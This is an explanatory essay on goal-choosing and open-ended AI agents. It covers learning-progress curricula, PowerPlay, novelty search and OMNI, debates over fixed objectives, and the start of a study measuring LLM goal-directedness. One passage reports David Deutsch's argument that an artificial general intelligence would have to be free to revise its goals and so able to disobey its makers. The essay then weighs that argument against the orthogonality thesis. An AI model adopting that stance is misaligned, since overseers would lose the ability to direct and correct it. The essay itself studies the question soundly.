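An autotelic agent needs two things for each goal, according to Colas and colleagues. One is a compact description of the goal, and the other is a function that measures how nearly the agent has achieved it. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, give the example of a wheeled robot that can push a ball. A goal g is a distance and direction for the ball to travel, and if the ball actually travels d, the robot scores

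R_g = exp(−‖g − d‖²).

Suppose a robot's goal is to move a ball one unit to the right. The robot scores 1 if it succeeds, 0.37 if the ball stays where it is, and 0.02 if the ball goes one unit to the left. That last attempt would have scored 1 if the goal had been to move the ball one unit to the left. The robot can work this out from its records without moving again, so it can often learn from failing at one goal how to achieve another.

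The robot repeats the following steps:

1. It observes the situation, including where the ball is.
2. It chooses a kind of goal, and then a particular goal of that kind.
3. It picks the movement that its records suggest will work best, usually with some random variation.
4. It makes the movement and measures what happened.
5. It scores the attempt, compares the score with earlier ones for similar goals, and updates its interest in that kind of goal.
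6. It stores the result and chooses again.

Some of the goals may be impossible. If the ball is in a square pen ten units wide, the robot can still set itself the goal of moving it a hundred units. It has to try such goals to find out that it makes no progress on them.

### Interest as a computed number

In the fifth step, interest is just a number. A simple rule is to divide the next period of practice in proportion to recent progress, so that the share for goals of kind k is

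share_k = |change in competence on k| / Σ |change in competence on j|,

where the sum runs over all the kinds of goal. As an illustration, suppose that a robot has four kinds of goal and measures its competence at each from 0 to 1.

| Kind of goal | Competence in an early period | Share of practice | Competence in a later period | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 → 0.5 | 80% | 0.85 → 0.90 | 20% |
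| B | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0% | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0% |
| C | 0 → 0 | 0% | 0 → 0 | 0% |
| D | 0.2 → 0.3 | 20% | 0.4 → 0.6 | 80% |

In the early period the robot gains 0.4 on A and 0.1 on D, so A gets four-fifths of the practice. Later it gains only 0.05 on A, because it has little left to learn there, and 0.2 on D, so D gets four-fifths. The robot ignores B because it has stopped improving at it, and C because it has never begun to improve at it. The same rule divides the robot's time throughout, although someone watching would say that it had lost interest in A and taken up D.

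An observer could mistake the robot's changes of goal for a series of unrelated whims. In the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, every change of goal counts against the hypothesis that a system is an agent, unless the hypothesis predicts the change. An observer who knew the robot's rule could predict its changes. If we loosened one of the robot's joints so that its competence at B fell from 0.9 to 0.7 in the later period, B would get 44% of the practice, the same as D, because the formula uses the size of the change and ignores its direction. Colas and colleagues say they use absolute progress because it sends agents back to skills that they are losing.

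Under the simple rule, a robot that never practises C can't discover that C has become possible, perhaps because of something it learned from A. Designers therefore make the agent choose at random some of the time. If the robot made a fifth of its choices at random in the early period, A would get 69% of the practice, D 21%, and B and C 5% each.

Chance can also produce apparent progress where there is none. Suppose one kind of goal is to win a coin toss, which the robot does half the time whatever it tries. If it measures its competence over two successive sets of 20 tosses, the two figures will differ by about 0.13 on average, which is more than its real progress on D in the early period. With 200 tosses in each set, the average difference falls to 0.04. A progress rule therefore resists noise only if the agent measures its competence well. Even so, it works better than the rival rule of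 choosing goals of medium difficulty. As Colas and colleagues point out, an agent can succeed at something half the time because it is still learning or because success depends on luck, and the rival rule doesn't distinguish these cases however long the agent practises.

### A robot with two joysticks

Forestier and colleagues implemented the loop on a real robot. Its arm has four joints, and 32 numbers determine each five-second movement. The arm can reach two joysticks, one that steers a toy robot that can hit a tennis ball and one that controls nothing. The ball turns on a light when it moves fast enough and sets off a sound when it reaches the edge of its arena.

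To make the sound, the robot must move its hand to the right joystick, move the joystick to turn the toy robot, and make the toy robot hit the ball. If it practised only making the sound, almost every attempt would fail in the same way, because most arm movements don't touch a joystick. A robot that also practises moving its hand soon gets better at it and begins to hit the joysticks, which gives it something new to improve at.

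Forestier and colleagues also added objects that the robot could observe but not affect. Two moved at random and six never moved. Nobody told the robot which objects it could control, or that some could serve as tools.

In the reported experiments, the robot acquired skills of increasing complexity, including using one tool to operate another. The experiments also showed that a robot can learn complex skills more efficiently by practising several kinds of goal than by practising only the complex ones. The system ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer, so self-chosen practice doesn't require a large neural network.

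### Predicting progress on thousands of goals

The robot had so few kinds of goal that it could keep a record for each. An agent that takes its goals in ordinary language may have too many for that. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on 25,000 goals for 500,000 episodes, an average of 20 attempts per goal. As with the coin tosses, 20 attempts are too few to measure a change in competence.

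Earlier designers had two ways around this problem. They could pause training periodically to test the agent on every goal, which takes a lot of computation. Or they could group the goals and measure progress for each group, which requires knowing in advance which goals belong together.

MAGELLAN has a language model estimate the progress instead. The model reads a goal and outputs C(g), its estimate of the probability that the agent will achieve it. Gaven and colleagues train it on the agent's recent successes and failures. They also keep older copies of the estimator, so that they can calculate

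progress on g = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|.

The agent then chooses some goals at random and the rest in proportion to this number. The share chosen at random falls over time from 100% to 20%. The estimator treats similar goals similarly, so success at growing one plant also raises its estimates for other plants. This lets the agent detect progress on goals it has never tried.

The test took place in Little-Zoo, a world described entirely in text. The agent can pick things up and combine them. It needs water to grow plants, plants to grow herbivores, and herbivores to grow carnivores. A goal consists of an instruction and a set of available objects. "Grow lion" is impossible, for example, if there is no water. In the experiment, 80% of the goals were impossible, 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores and 0.1% growing carnivores. The agent was Flan-T5,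 a small language model with 248 million parameters.

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with three other ways of choosing goals: at random, using a separate record for each goal, and using a record for each group of goals that an expert had defined. They ran each method eight times. Of the methods that didn't use the expert's groups, only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% on all four kinds of achievable goal.

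However, the agent with expert groups learned faster. Its designers had put all the impossible goals into a separate group. When this agent explored at random, it chose among five groups, so one in five of its random choices was a carnivore goal, compared with only one in a thousand for MAGELLAN, which chose among individual goals. Most of the remaining advantage of expert knowledge may therefore come from knowing what not to try, which people starting a new line of research rarely know.

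Gaven and colleagues also tested how well the estimators predicted the agent's success rate on goals it hadn't trained on. The table gives the average gap between the predicted and actual rates.

| Kind of new goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Record for each expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick something up | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
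| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

A method that keeps a separate record for each goal has no data on a new goal, so it always predicts failure. It scored perfectly on carnivores only because its agent never learned to grow any.

Before training, a map of the language model's internal representations showed no visible grouping of goals. After training, similar goals lay close together, and most of the impossible ones lay apart. When Gaven and colleagues kept the language model from changing during training, the results were poor.

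Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals partway through training. In a run where the agent was just learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN favoured the new carnivore goals and did as well as the method with expert groups. In a run where the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had no preference to carry over, and the expert groups helped the agent find something learnable sooner. They advise against generalising from their small model and controlled test world to open-ended learning in the real world.

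### PowerPlay

In Little-Zoo, the agent chooses from existing goals. *POWERPLAY*, a system designed by Schmidhuber (2011), creates its own tasks. Schmidhuber observes that computer scientists usually look for a solution to a given problem, and proposes searching for a problem and its solution together. He mentions the claim that scientists often invent problems to suit their methods, and says that his algorithm formalises this.

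PowerPlay starts with a solver, which can be any program or neural network, and a list of the tasks it has already learned. A search procedure then proposes one small program after another. Each has a limited time to do three things:

1. Invent a task T.
2. Modify a copy of the present solver.
3. Show that the present solver can't do T, while the modified one can do T and every earlier task on the list.

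If a program does all three, PowerPlay adds T to the list, adopts the modified solver and begins again. Otherwise it tries another program.

The search favours short programs. In one version, if the time limit is t, a program of L bits may run for t / 2^L steps. With a limit of 1,024 steps, a three-bit program gets 128 steps and a ten-bit program gets one. If no program works, the limit doubles. The "simplest" unsolved task is therefore the one that takes the least time to find, learn and check, which may not look simple to a person.

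PowerPlay could invent trivial tasks, for example by storing the answer to each new one in unused memory. Schmidhuber argues that it can't do this forever because it will eventually run out of memory, and that reusing an old skill will often be quicker anyway. A new task may also be to perform old tasks faster or with a smaller solver. This pushes the solver towards general methods, which then make many untried tasks too easy to count as new.

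The requirement to keep old skills could also make each step slower than the last. PowerPlay reduces this slowdown by recording which parts of the solver each task uses. If a modification changes only a few parts, PowerPlay has to recheck only the tasks that depend on them.

Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tried two versions in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (2012). In the first, a neural network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. To invent a task, the system picked a point and required the opposite of the label that the network currently gave it. The boundary between the two labels was nearly straight at first and became more crooked as the tasks accumulated. The tasks got harder in this sense, but they were arbitrary, because no point had a correct label.

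In the second version, a network with 80 computing neurons moved a simulated eye over a photograph of the city of Lugano. Over eight hours on an ordinary PC, it learned to solve 340 tasks it had set itself. Only 67 of these were new sequences of eye movements, the longest of them 27 steps. The other 273 made the network simpler or more efficient. Learning a new sequence changed an average of only 2.9 of the network's 1,120 connections, so the network was reusing most of what it had learned.

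A task in this experiment began as a set of numbers fed into the network. If the network then halted, its internal state at that point became the goal, and from then on it had to reach the same state whenever it received those numbers. A state became a goal only because the network had already reached it, not because of any problem in the photograph. Srivastava and colleagues concede that people may find it hard to say what such a task means, and compare this to parents watching a baby play.

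They didn't test whether any of this helps with tasks that people set. Schmidhuber thinks it often should, though he admits invented tasks could slow the learning of some external ones. He also acknowledges that the search is greedy. It always takes the available task that needs the least computation, and a long run of easy tasks may delay harder ones from which the solver would have learned more.

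### Goals that begin with a failed expectation

The ball-pushing robot and PowerPlay can choose goals when nothing has gone wrong. Researchers in automated planning have a different design, called goal-driven autonomy, in which the agent starts with a task and a plan. When an expectation fails, it looks for an explanation and forms a new goal, as in Cox's scheme. It then decides how to rank that goal against its existing ones.

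A hospital robot carrying medicine to a ward might expect its wheels to grip the floor but find that they slip. An ordinary planner might look for another route to the ward. A robot with goal-driven autonomy first tries to explain why its wheels slipped, and its new goal depends on the explanation. It forms the goal of warning the staff if the best explanation is a leaking pipe, or of getting a repair if the best explanation is a worn tyre. It then has to decide whether to deliver the medicine first.

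If the floors stay dry and the tyres stay sound, the hospital robot forms no new goals and keeps delivering medicine. An autotelic robot in the same corridors would keep choosing goals for as long as it was getting better at something. It might practise skidding on a wet floor without trying to find the source of the water.

Each design has part of problem-driven behaviour. With goal-driven autonomy, an inquiry starts from something the agent has noticed, whereas an autotelic agent shifts its interests and drops whatever it no longer learns from. The ecologist did both when she turned from the dying trout to the oxygen readings. An agent with goal-driven autonomy could notice that the readings contradicted its expectations, but it would study them for two years only if its rules linked an unexplained reading to a goal of explaining it.

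### What the designer still fixes

According to Colas and colleagues, a fully autotelic agent would have to learn how to represent goals, which representations count as valid goals, how to choose among them, and how to tell whether it has achieved one, as well as how to achieve them. They call any agent that chooses its own goals "autotelic". In the simplest such agents, a designer supplies the goal representation, the set of valid goals, and the test for success.

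| System | Possible goals | Reason for choosing a goal | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with joysticks | Those that the engineer's formulas can generate from its measurements | Progress in competence | A score calculated from the measurements |
| MAGELLAN | A set of instructions and scenes | Estimated progress in competence | A signal from the simulated world |
| PowerPlay with the photograph | Number codes for eye-movement tasks, and simplifications of the network | Least time to find, learn and check | Halting in the recorded state, or a measurable saving |
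| Goal-driven autonomy | Those that its rules can derive from an explanation | A failed expectation, and the priorities it was given | The condition stated in the goal |

The third column matters most for whether interests can shift. People wrote the rule for choosing in all four systems, and none of the systems can replace progress, speed or surprise with a different criterion. But the same rule can still produce different interests. Two copies of the robot with different arms, for example, would improve at different things and so practise different goals.

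The way an agent represents goals limits how novel its goals can be. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, call the representation of goals "of paramount importance" for agents that choose their own. A robot whose goals are all positions of a ball can become very good at moving balls, but it can't decide to find out what the ball is made of. Many agents learn their representations from what they have already seen, so they can only aim for similar outcomes.

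One of the systems that Colas and colleagues review, IMAGINE, partly overcomes this limit by using language. It finds patterns in the sentences that describe its known goals and recombines their parts to form new ones. If it had learned "water the plant" and "lift the lamp", it could set itself the goal of watering the lamp. It also learns to judge for itself whether it has achieved the goal a sentence describes. Inventing goals this way improved its exploration and its ability to handle new instructions. But it still depends on people's descriptions to learn what the words mean, and it can produce a new goal without any reason to think the goal is worth pursuing.

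Whether an agent sets its own goals can also depend on where we draw its boundary, even when its code stays the same. DeepMind's game-playing program Agent57 has a mechanism that picks how much weight to give curiosity and the game score at the start of each episode. Its designers described this as a way of adjusting the reward from outside the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that if we count the mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 chooses its own goals and is autotelic.

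Almost all the goals in this work concern the state of the world, such as where a ball is or whether a plant has grown. Colas and colleagues would like agents to also set goals about their own knowledge, as a person might decide to learn about knitting to make a friend a pullover. Their closest examples are agents that explore a simulated environment to answer a question, but in those experiments a person asks the question.

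## The view that open-ended inquiry needs no fixed objective

Robots that choose their own goals still do so by a rule a programmer wrote, such as "practise whatever you are improving at". Some researchers have a more basic objection to setting objectives, which is that aiming at a result can stop a search from reaching it.

The best-known evidence comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program tests a population of candidate solutions, breeds from the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this many times. Usually a fitness function ranks candidates by how close they come to the objective. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) dropped the fitness function and bred from the candidates that behaved least like earlier ones.

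### Dead ends near the exit

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a search that follows the objective is unlikely to solve it in a reasonable time. With a woven finger trap, for example, pulling your fingers apart tightens the trap, so to get free you first have to push them together, which looks like the opposite of progress. Lehman and Stanley call the intermediate results that do lead to a solution stepping stones, and they argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the harder it is to know its stepping stones in advance. Designers can sometimes get around deception by setting a series of graded tasks, but only if they already know the stepping stones.

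They tested this with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network drives the robot, using six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that act as a compass pointing to the exit. The program has to find a network that can drive through the maze, which is harder than finding a route on a map. The ordinary fitness function is

f = b − d,

where d is the robot's straight-line distance from the exit when its time runs out, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive.

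The maze has dead ends that stop close to the exit. A robot that drives into one gets a high score, so the program breeds from it, and soon every robot drives into the same dead end. A robot on the right route might have to finish further from the exit, and the program would discard it for its low score.

### Novelty search

Novelty search leaves the rest of the evolutionary program alone and changes the score. In the maze it works like this:

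1. Start with a population of small, simple networks.
2. Let each network drive the robot for a fixed time, and record where the robot ends up.
3. Compare that point with the end points of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots.
4. If the point is far enough from the others, add it to the archive.
5. Breed from the networks with the most novel end points, making random changes that sometimes add neurons or connections.
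6. Stop if a robot has reached the exit, and otherwise return to step 2.

The novelty of an end point x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours,

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μ_i),

where μ_i is the i-th nearest neighbour and, in the maze, dist is the squared distance. Suppose that k is 3. A robot that stops 1, 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2. Another that stops 5, 6 and 7 units from its neighbours has a novelty of about 37, so the program breeds from it even if it is further from the exit. As its descendants fill that part of the maze, stopping there becomes less novel and the search moves on. Similarly, a dead end is worth visiting only until enough robots have stopped in it.

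Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on two mazes, with up to 250,000 robots per run. As a control, they also gave robots random scores.

| Robots scored on | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average to find a solution, and the search that rewarded closeness to the exit needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than breeding from robots at random. The paper gives three successes for closeness there in one passage and four in a later one.

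The control also shows that novelty search is not just wandering. *Novelty search*, a theoretical study, proposes that in the long run the method behaves like a uniform random search of the possible behaviours. This is different from trying random networks, because many networks may drive the robot into the same nearby wall. The program can influence end points only by changing the networks, but penalising crowded end points gradually spreads the robots evenly through the maze. If the maze is small enough, one of them will reach the exit.

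A second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.0 metres, and those from a search for distance averaged 2.9. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, twice the best distance from the other method. Walking requires the legs to swing back and forth, but early in a search, robots that swing their legs tend to fall over, and a search for distance will select robots that fall further forwards instead. More than 40% of the searches for distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

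These results count against particular measures of progress, not necessarily against having an objective. If the fitness function had used distance along the corridors instead of straight-line distance, the dead ends would have scored badly and the robots would have had a reliable guide to the exit. But calculating that distance requires a map of the maze. Lehman and Stanley are interested in problems for which nobody has a map, and they warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general.

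### When novelty search fails

Novelty search solved the hard maze in only 5 of 100 runs after two outer walls were removed. Robots could then drive out into empty space, where each slightly different direction gave a new end point without helping the networks learn to navigate corridors. Searching for closeness to the goal did no better, with 2 of 100.

The method also depends on how researchers choose to describe behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots equally far from the exit then counted as behaving identically, so a robot in a dead end could make one on the right route look unoriginal. When they instead divided the maze into a grid of just 16 squares, the search took about three times as long but still worked, because robots that were far apart still counted as different.

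*BR-NS* (2021) points out that when a description of behaviour has a great many dimensions, the nearest and furthest neighbours can be almost equally far away, which makes novelty much less informative. Yet Lehman and Stanley found no significant loss of performance when they recorded each robot's position 200 times, giving 400 numbers. These numbers don't vary independently, because a robot can't be far from where it was a moment ago, so the problem may matter more for behaviour with less structure.

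Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, argue that a good description of behaviour should treat two networks as the same if their descendants have the same chances of reaching each level of fitness. Suppose two robots stop in the same corner, one after steering carefully round the walls and the other after scraping along them. If careful steering is more likely to lead to a solution, a description based on end points may lose the careful robot. Their experiments largely supported this account, but designers can't use it to choose a description, because calculating the chances for every network would already reveal the best network.

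They also note that the designer needs to know which features of behaviour affect success, though not how. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it stopped because they wanted one that reached a particular place. The objective therefore had some influence on the search, through their choice of how to describe the robots.

Novelty search does not select for improvements to a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest passing promising results to an ordinary search for fitness, or rewarding novelty and fitness together. In a later variant, a candidate is rewarded for novelty only if it meets a minimum standard. They compare this to natural evolution, in which organisms must survive and reproduce but can do so in endlessly different ways. However, they say there is no evidence that evolution is explicitly a search for novelty.

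They also recognise that novelty can be dull. After solving the maze, the program could go on forever producing robots that stop a centimetre from where any earlier robot stopped.

### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter definition. Suppose an observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs, proofs or game moves. The system is open-ended for that observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable.

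To make this precise, let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the T-th product after studying only the first t. The system's products are novel if, for every t and every T after t, there is some later T′ with

L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

In other words, an observer who stops studying will eventually find the products harder to predict. The products are learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

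L(t′, T) < L(t, T),

so that studying more of them always helps with those still to come.

A screen that shows coin tosses is not open-ended, because an observer who knows the odds can predict the thousandth toss as well as the tenth. The robots that stop at ever more points in the maze fail for a similar reason. A machine that invented an unrelated code every morning might be novel, but knowing yesterday's code would not help anyone read today's. A good mathematician's work could be both novel and learnable. A student who stopped reading her papers after five years would find the later ones increasingly baffling, while a student who kept up would find them easier.

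The definition is relative to an observer, so the same papers might be open-ended to the student and predictable to a colleague. It also doesn't depend on whether the system has an objective. Hughes and colleagues give DeepMind's AlphaGo as an example, because its moves surprised expert players, who could then learn from them. But DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win at Go, which is a fixed objective. If AlphaGo qualifies, a system can be open-ended and still have a fixed objective, though this may be hard to achieve when the system can meet the objective by reaching a dead end.

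### Asking a language model what is interesting

One way to deal with dull novelty is to let a person guide the search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) proposes this for mazes like the one above, but a person can't examine thousands of candidates a day.

Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune (2023) proposed a substitute in *OMNI*, short for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness". It addresses a weakness of rewarding learning progress. A robot that has learned to push a ball 50 centimetres might keep earning reward for slight improvements at pushing it 51 centimetres, then 52. OMNI describes the tasks in words and uses a language model to select those that would be interesting, given what the agent can already do. The agent then mostly practises the selected tasks on which it is also making progress.

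The OMNI paper tests its method in several simulated worlds, including Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Agents trained with OMNI learned more than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. A successor, OMNI-EPIC, also has language models write the code for new environments, so nobody has to list the tasks beforehand.

The language model has learned what people find interesting from their writing, so it should be good at rejecting the 51-centimetre push, but perhaps less good at recognising a question whose interest nobody has yet noticed. Ting and colleagues point out that scientists judge whether an idea is worth pursuing by asking, for example, whether it is plausible, fits the evidence and would unify or explain other findings. These standards are often tacit, so a model trained on scientific papers may learn them only in part. Ting and colleagues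 also worry that scientists' own standards could drift towards whatever AI makes easy.

OMNI still gives the agent a measure to follow. The measure is much richer than a distance, but the agent plays no part in choosing it.

### Deutsch on choosing problems

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that a system with no say in its objective could not have general intelligence. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and later essays, he agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising them, rather than extracting it from experience or from rewards and punishments. He thinks an inquiry begins with a problem, by which he means a conflict between ideas.

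David Deutsch calls people universal explainers because he thinks they can in principle explain anything that has an explanation. A universal explainer must be able to criticise any of its ideas, including those about which problems matter and what would count as solving them. A program with a fixed objective can't do this, because its designers have prevented it from criticising that objective. He concludes that an artificial general intelligence would have to be free to choose and revise its problems, and therefore able to disobey the people who made it.

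Suppose the ecologist's employer had told her to name the cause of the trout deaths, and she found that the trout were alive and had swum up a river. This discovery would show that the aim itself was mistaken, so a person would drop the question and perhaps ask why the trout left. An agent rewarded only for naming a cause of death would have to keep looking for one.

One possible objection comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, an agent could understand every argument against its goal and not be moved by any of them, much as a chess program could in principle model an opponent who wants to lose without adopting that goal. The trout example doesn't refute this, because the aim in that example rested on a false factual assumption. An aim like "learn as much as possible"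 doesn't obviously rest on one.

Deutsch could answer that the goal of learning as much as possible contains a theory of what learning is, and that the theory could be wrong. Two people who share this goal may disagree about whether memorising the periodic table counts. To settle this they would need another standard, such as what helps them explain things, and they could later question that one too. An agent can have aims and still revise them in this way, provided that none is permanently exempt from revision in light of the others. It is much clearer that a very capable agent could be like this than that it must be, as Deutsch believes.

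### Problems that come from needs

In *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI*, Omeonga wa Kayembe (2025) also argues that people can do something machines can't, but she attributes this ability to the body. She distinguishes problem-solving, which is carrying out a strategy to reach a goal, from problem-seeking, which is identifying what the goal should be. Her concept of problem-seeking includes feeling hungry and wanting fulfilment, so it is broader than noticing an unanswered question.

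She calls problem-seeking a bodily function. Signals from the body, mostly outside awareness, make some tasks more urgent than others, and people know to stop when they feel satisfied. She accepts the orthogonality thesis for AI, where designers supply the goal and the system optimises for it, but rejects it for people, because people's goals and their pursuit of those goals continually shape each other. A program that plans deliveries can do its job without a body, but on her view it can't decide that something other than deliveries needs doing.

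She analysed the titles and descriptions of 157 YouTube videos about AI. These can show what people hope for and fear, such as productivity gains or job losses, but they can't show whether problem-seeking requires a body.

The claim also requires an account of what a body contributes that a designer couldn't build in. A robot might monitor its battery, temperature and joint wear, and give priority to whichever is furthest from a safe level. It would then have something like needs, with a signal to stop when it had met them. Omeonga wa Kayembe could reply that the robot wouldn't feel anything, but we'd then need a reason to think that the feeling, and not just the signal, affects which problems an agent finds. It is also hard to see which bodily need made the ecologist spend two years on oxygen readings, though the satisfaction of solving a puzzle might be one.

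Deutsch would disagree with her about people as well as machines. If our needs determine our final goals, evolution has given each of us something much like a fixed objective. Deutsch thinks people can reject what evolution gave them, as a hunger striker does.

### The same path under two utility functions

A common reply to this view is that an agent without a fixed objective just has a higher-level goal. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty". Wiegand, in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, describes a simplified version as having two objectives, to spread out over the whole space and to pack the archive as efficiently as possible. The archive converges on a set of points with no large gaps or near-duplicates. *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025), a proposal for societies of "goal-free" agents, says that curiosity would drive them, which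 could also count as a goal.

We can test the reply with MEG, which measures how much better a utility function predicts behaviour than chance does. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms at each of 100 steps, and spends the first 50 steps in room A and the last 50 in room B.

Let the utility function give 1 for each step in A. An agent that pursued this goal imperfectly would choose A with the same probability p at every step, so the log-probability of the path we saw is

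50 × log p + 50 × log(1 − p).

This is highest when p is one half, which is the same as chance. The agent's MEG is therefore 0 for being in A, for being in B, and for any other utility function that depends only on which room the agent is in.

Now suppose the agent's utility is its learning progress. It earns 2 for each step in A and 1 for each step in B, but after 50 visits to a room it has nothing left to learn there. It also discounts the future, so that a reward now is worth slightly more than the same reward later. We add the number of visits to each room to our model, since the rewards depend on it. The agent does best by collecting all the 2s and then all the 1s, which means 50 steps in A followed by 50 in B. Any other path earns less. The predicted probability of each choice can therefore come as close to 1 as we like, and

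MEG = 100 × (log 1 − log ½) = 100 ln 2 ≈ 69 nats.

This is the highest possible score for 100 choices between two options, so an agent that looked aimless under one description is perfectly goal-directed under another.

The result depends on the discounting. Without it, all of the roughly 10^29 paths with 50 visits to each room earn the same total of 150. The best prediction then spreads its probability over all of them, and MEG falls to about 2.5 nats. Knowing that the agent wants to learn therefore helps very little in predicting the order in which it visits the rooms, unless we also know that it wants to learn as much as it can as soon as it can.

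Shah's objection also makes a score of 69 nats less impressive. Once the model includes visit counts, each possible path has its own sequence of counts, and we could write a utility function that rewards exactly that sequence. A path chosen by tossing a coin would then also score 69 nats.

Learning progress is a better explanation than a tailor-made utility function because we can write it down before watching the agent, using only a few numbers. It also predicts what would happen if we changed the rooms. If 20 visits were enough to learn everything in room A, the agent should leave after 20, whereas an agent following a timetable would stay for 50. If we had instead rewarded the agent for entering whichever room it had visited less often, it would have kept alternating between the two. We can therefore test the reply, as long as whoever makes it states the higher-level goal in advance.

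A shift in an agent's interests therefore doesn't show that it lacks a fixed objective. In novelty search, too, the score for stopping at a particular point in the maze changes as the archive grows, but the rule for calculating it stays the same.

However, calling novelty a goal doesn't change the result in the hard maze, where the robots found the exit much more often when their score had nothing to do with it. Nor does it give us a reason to reward the robots for getting closer to the exit.

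### Revising the measure

In the example, we set the value of a step at 2 in A and 1 in B. Suppose that A contains old telephone directories and B contains physics experiments, and that we measure learning by how much better the agent gets at predicting what it will see next. The agent might improve faster by memorising telephone numbers, so it spends its first 50 steps on the directories. A person might read them for ten steps, decide that she didn't care about this kind of learning, and move to B.

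Her leaving early is a mistake under the original measure. We could say that she had always wanted to understand things and not just predict them, but that would widen her goal after the fact, as we could do with the ecologist.

We can often tell whether a machine's measure itself has changed by looking at how the machine works. None of the curious or goal-setting agents described so far, PowerPlay included, can replace the measure that its programmers wrote. To revise its measure for a reason, an agent would need a representation of the measure, a way to change it, and other standards by which to judge the change. Such an agent could stop counting the telephone numbers as worth learning if we showed it that they were all out of date, even though memorising them would still have earned it reward under the old measure.

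An agent like this might still have started with a measure that somebody else chose, but people don't choose the curiosity they are born with either.

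## Do language-model agents pursue the goals they are given?

A language-model agent usually gets its goal as a sentence, whereas a curious robot adjusts its behaviour to increase a number that a programmer defined. Someone writes "build the tallest tower you can", and a program runs a large language model in a loop, carrying out each action the model chooses and returning the result as text. The agent typically gets no reward as it works, and the loop runs whether or not the model pursues the goal. If the tower is shorter than it could have been, the agent may have been unable to build a taller one, or it may have had the ability and not used it.

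### The share of its ability that an agent uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these cases apart. By goal-directedness they mean an agent's tendency to use whatever abilities and resources it has to achieve a given goal. Their measure, capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random),

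where R_actual is the agent's average performance, R_random is what it would achieve by acting at random, and R_full is what it would achieve by making full use of its abilities.

Suppose an agent has three blocks, 9, 7 and 5 cm tall, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Random choices give towers of 16, 14 and 12 cm equally often, or 14 cm on average. If the agent can measure well enough to find the two tallest blocks every time, R_full is 16 cm. If its towers actually average 15 cm, its GD is (15 − 14) / (16 − 14) = 0.5.

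An agent that is bad at measuring might average 15 cm even when it does its best. Its R_full is 15 cm and its GD is 1, although its towers are no taller than the other agent's. MEG, which Everitt also helped to develop, would give both agents the same score if they chose each pair of blocks equally often, because it doesn't account for what they could have done. A GD below 0 means the agent does worse than chance, and a GD above 1 means the researchers have underestimated its abilities.

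Shah, who co-wrote the paper, has objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. GD also avoids this objection, because the researchers write the goal down before the agent acts.

### Measuring and stacking

Everitt and colleagues use a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can reason in writing before each action, such as measuring block A or stacking A on B, and the program returns the result. Measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In the prompt, the researchers warn the model about this noise, suggest measuring more than once, and set no limit on the number of measurements.

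If one block is 9 cm tall and another is 8 cm, a single measurement of each puts them in the wrong order about one time in five. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to less than one time in a hundred.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
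| Cognitive Effort | Read the heights in the prompt and say how to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same puzzle and then build the towers | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

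To make Plan and Execute harder, the program replaced the model's action with a random one 20% of the time. It also added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its reply 20% of the time.

To find R_full for Information Gathering, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then repeated a simulation 10,000 times:

1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's real attempts at the task.
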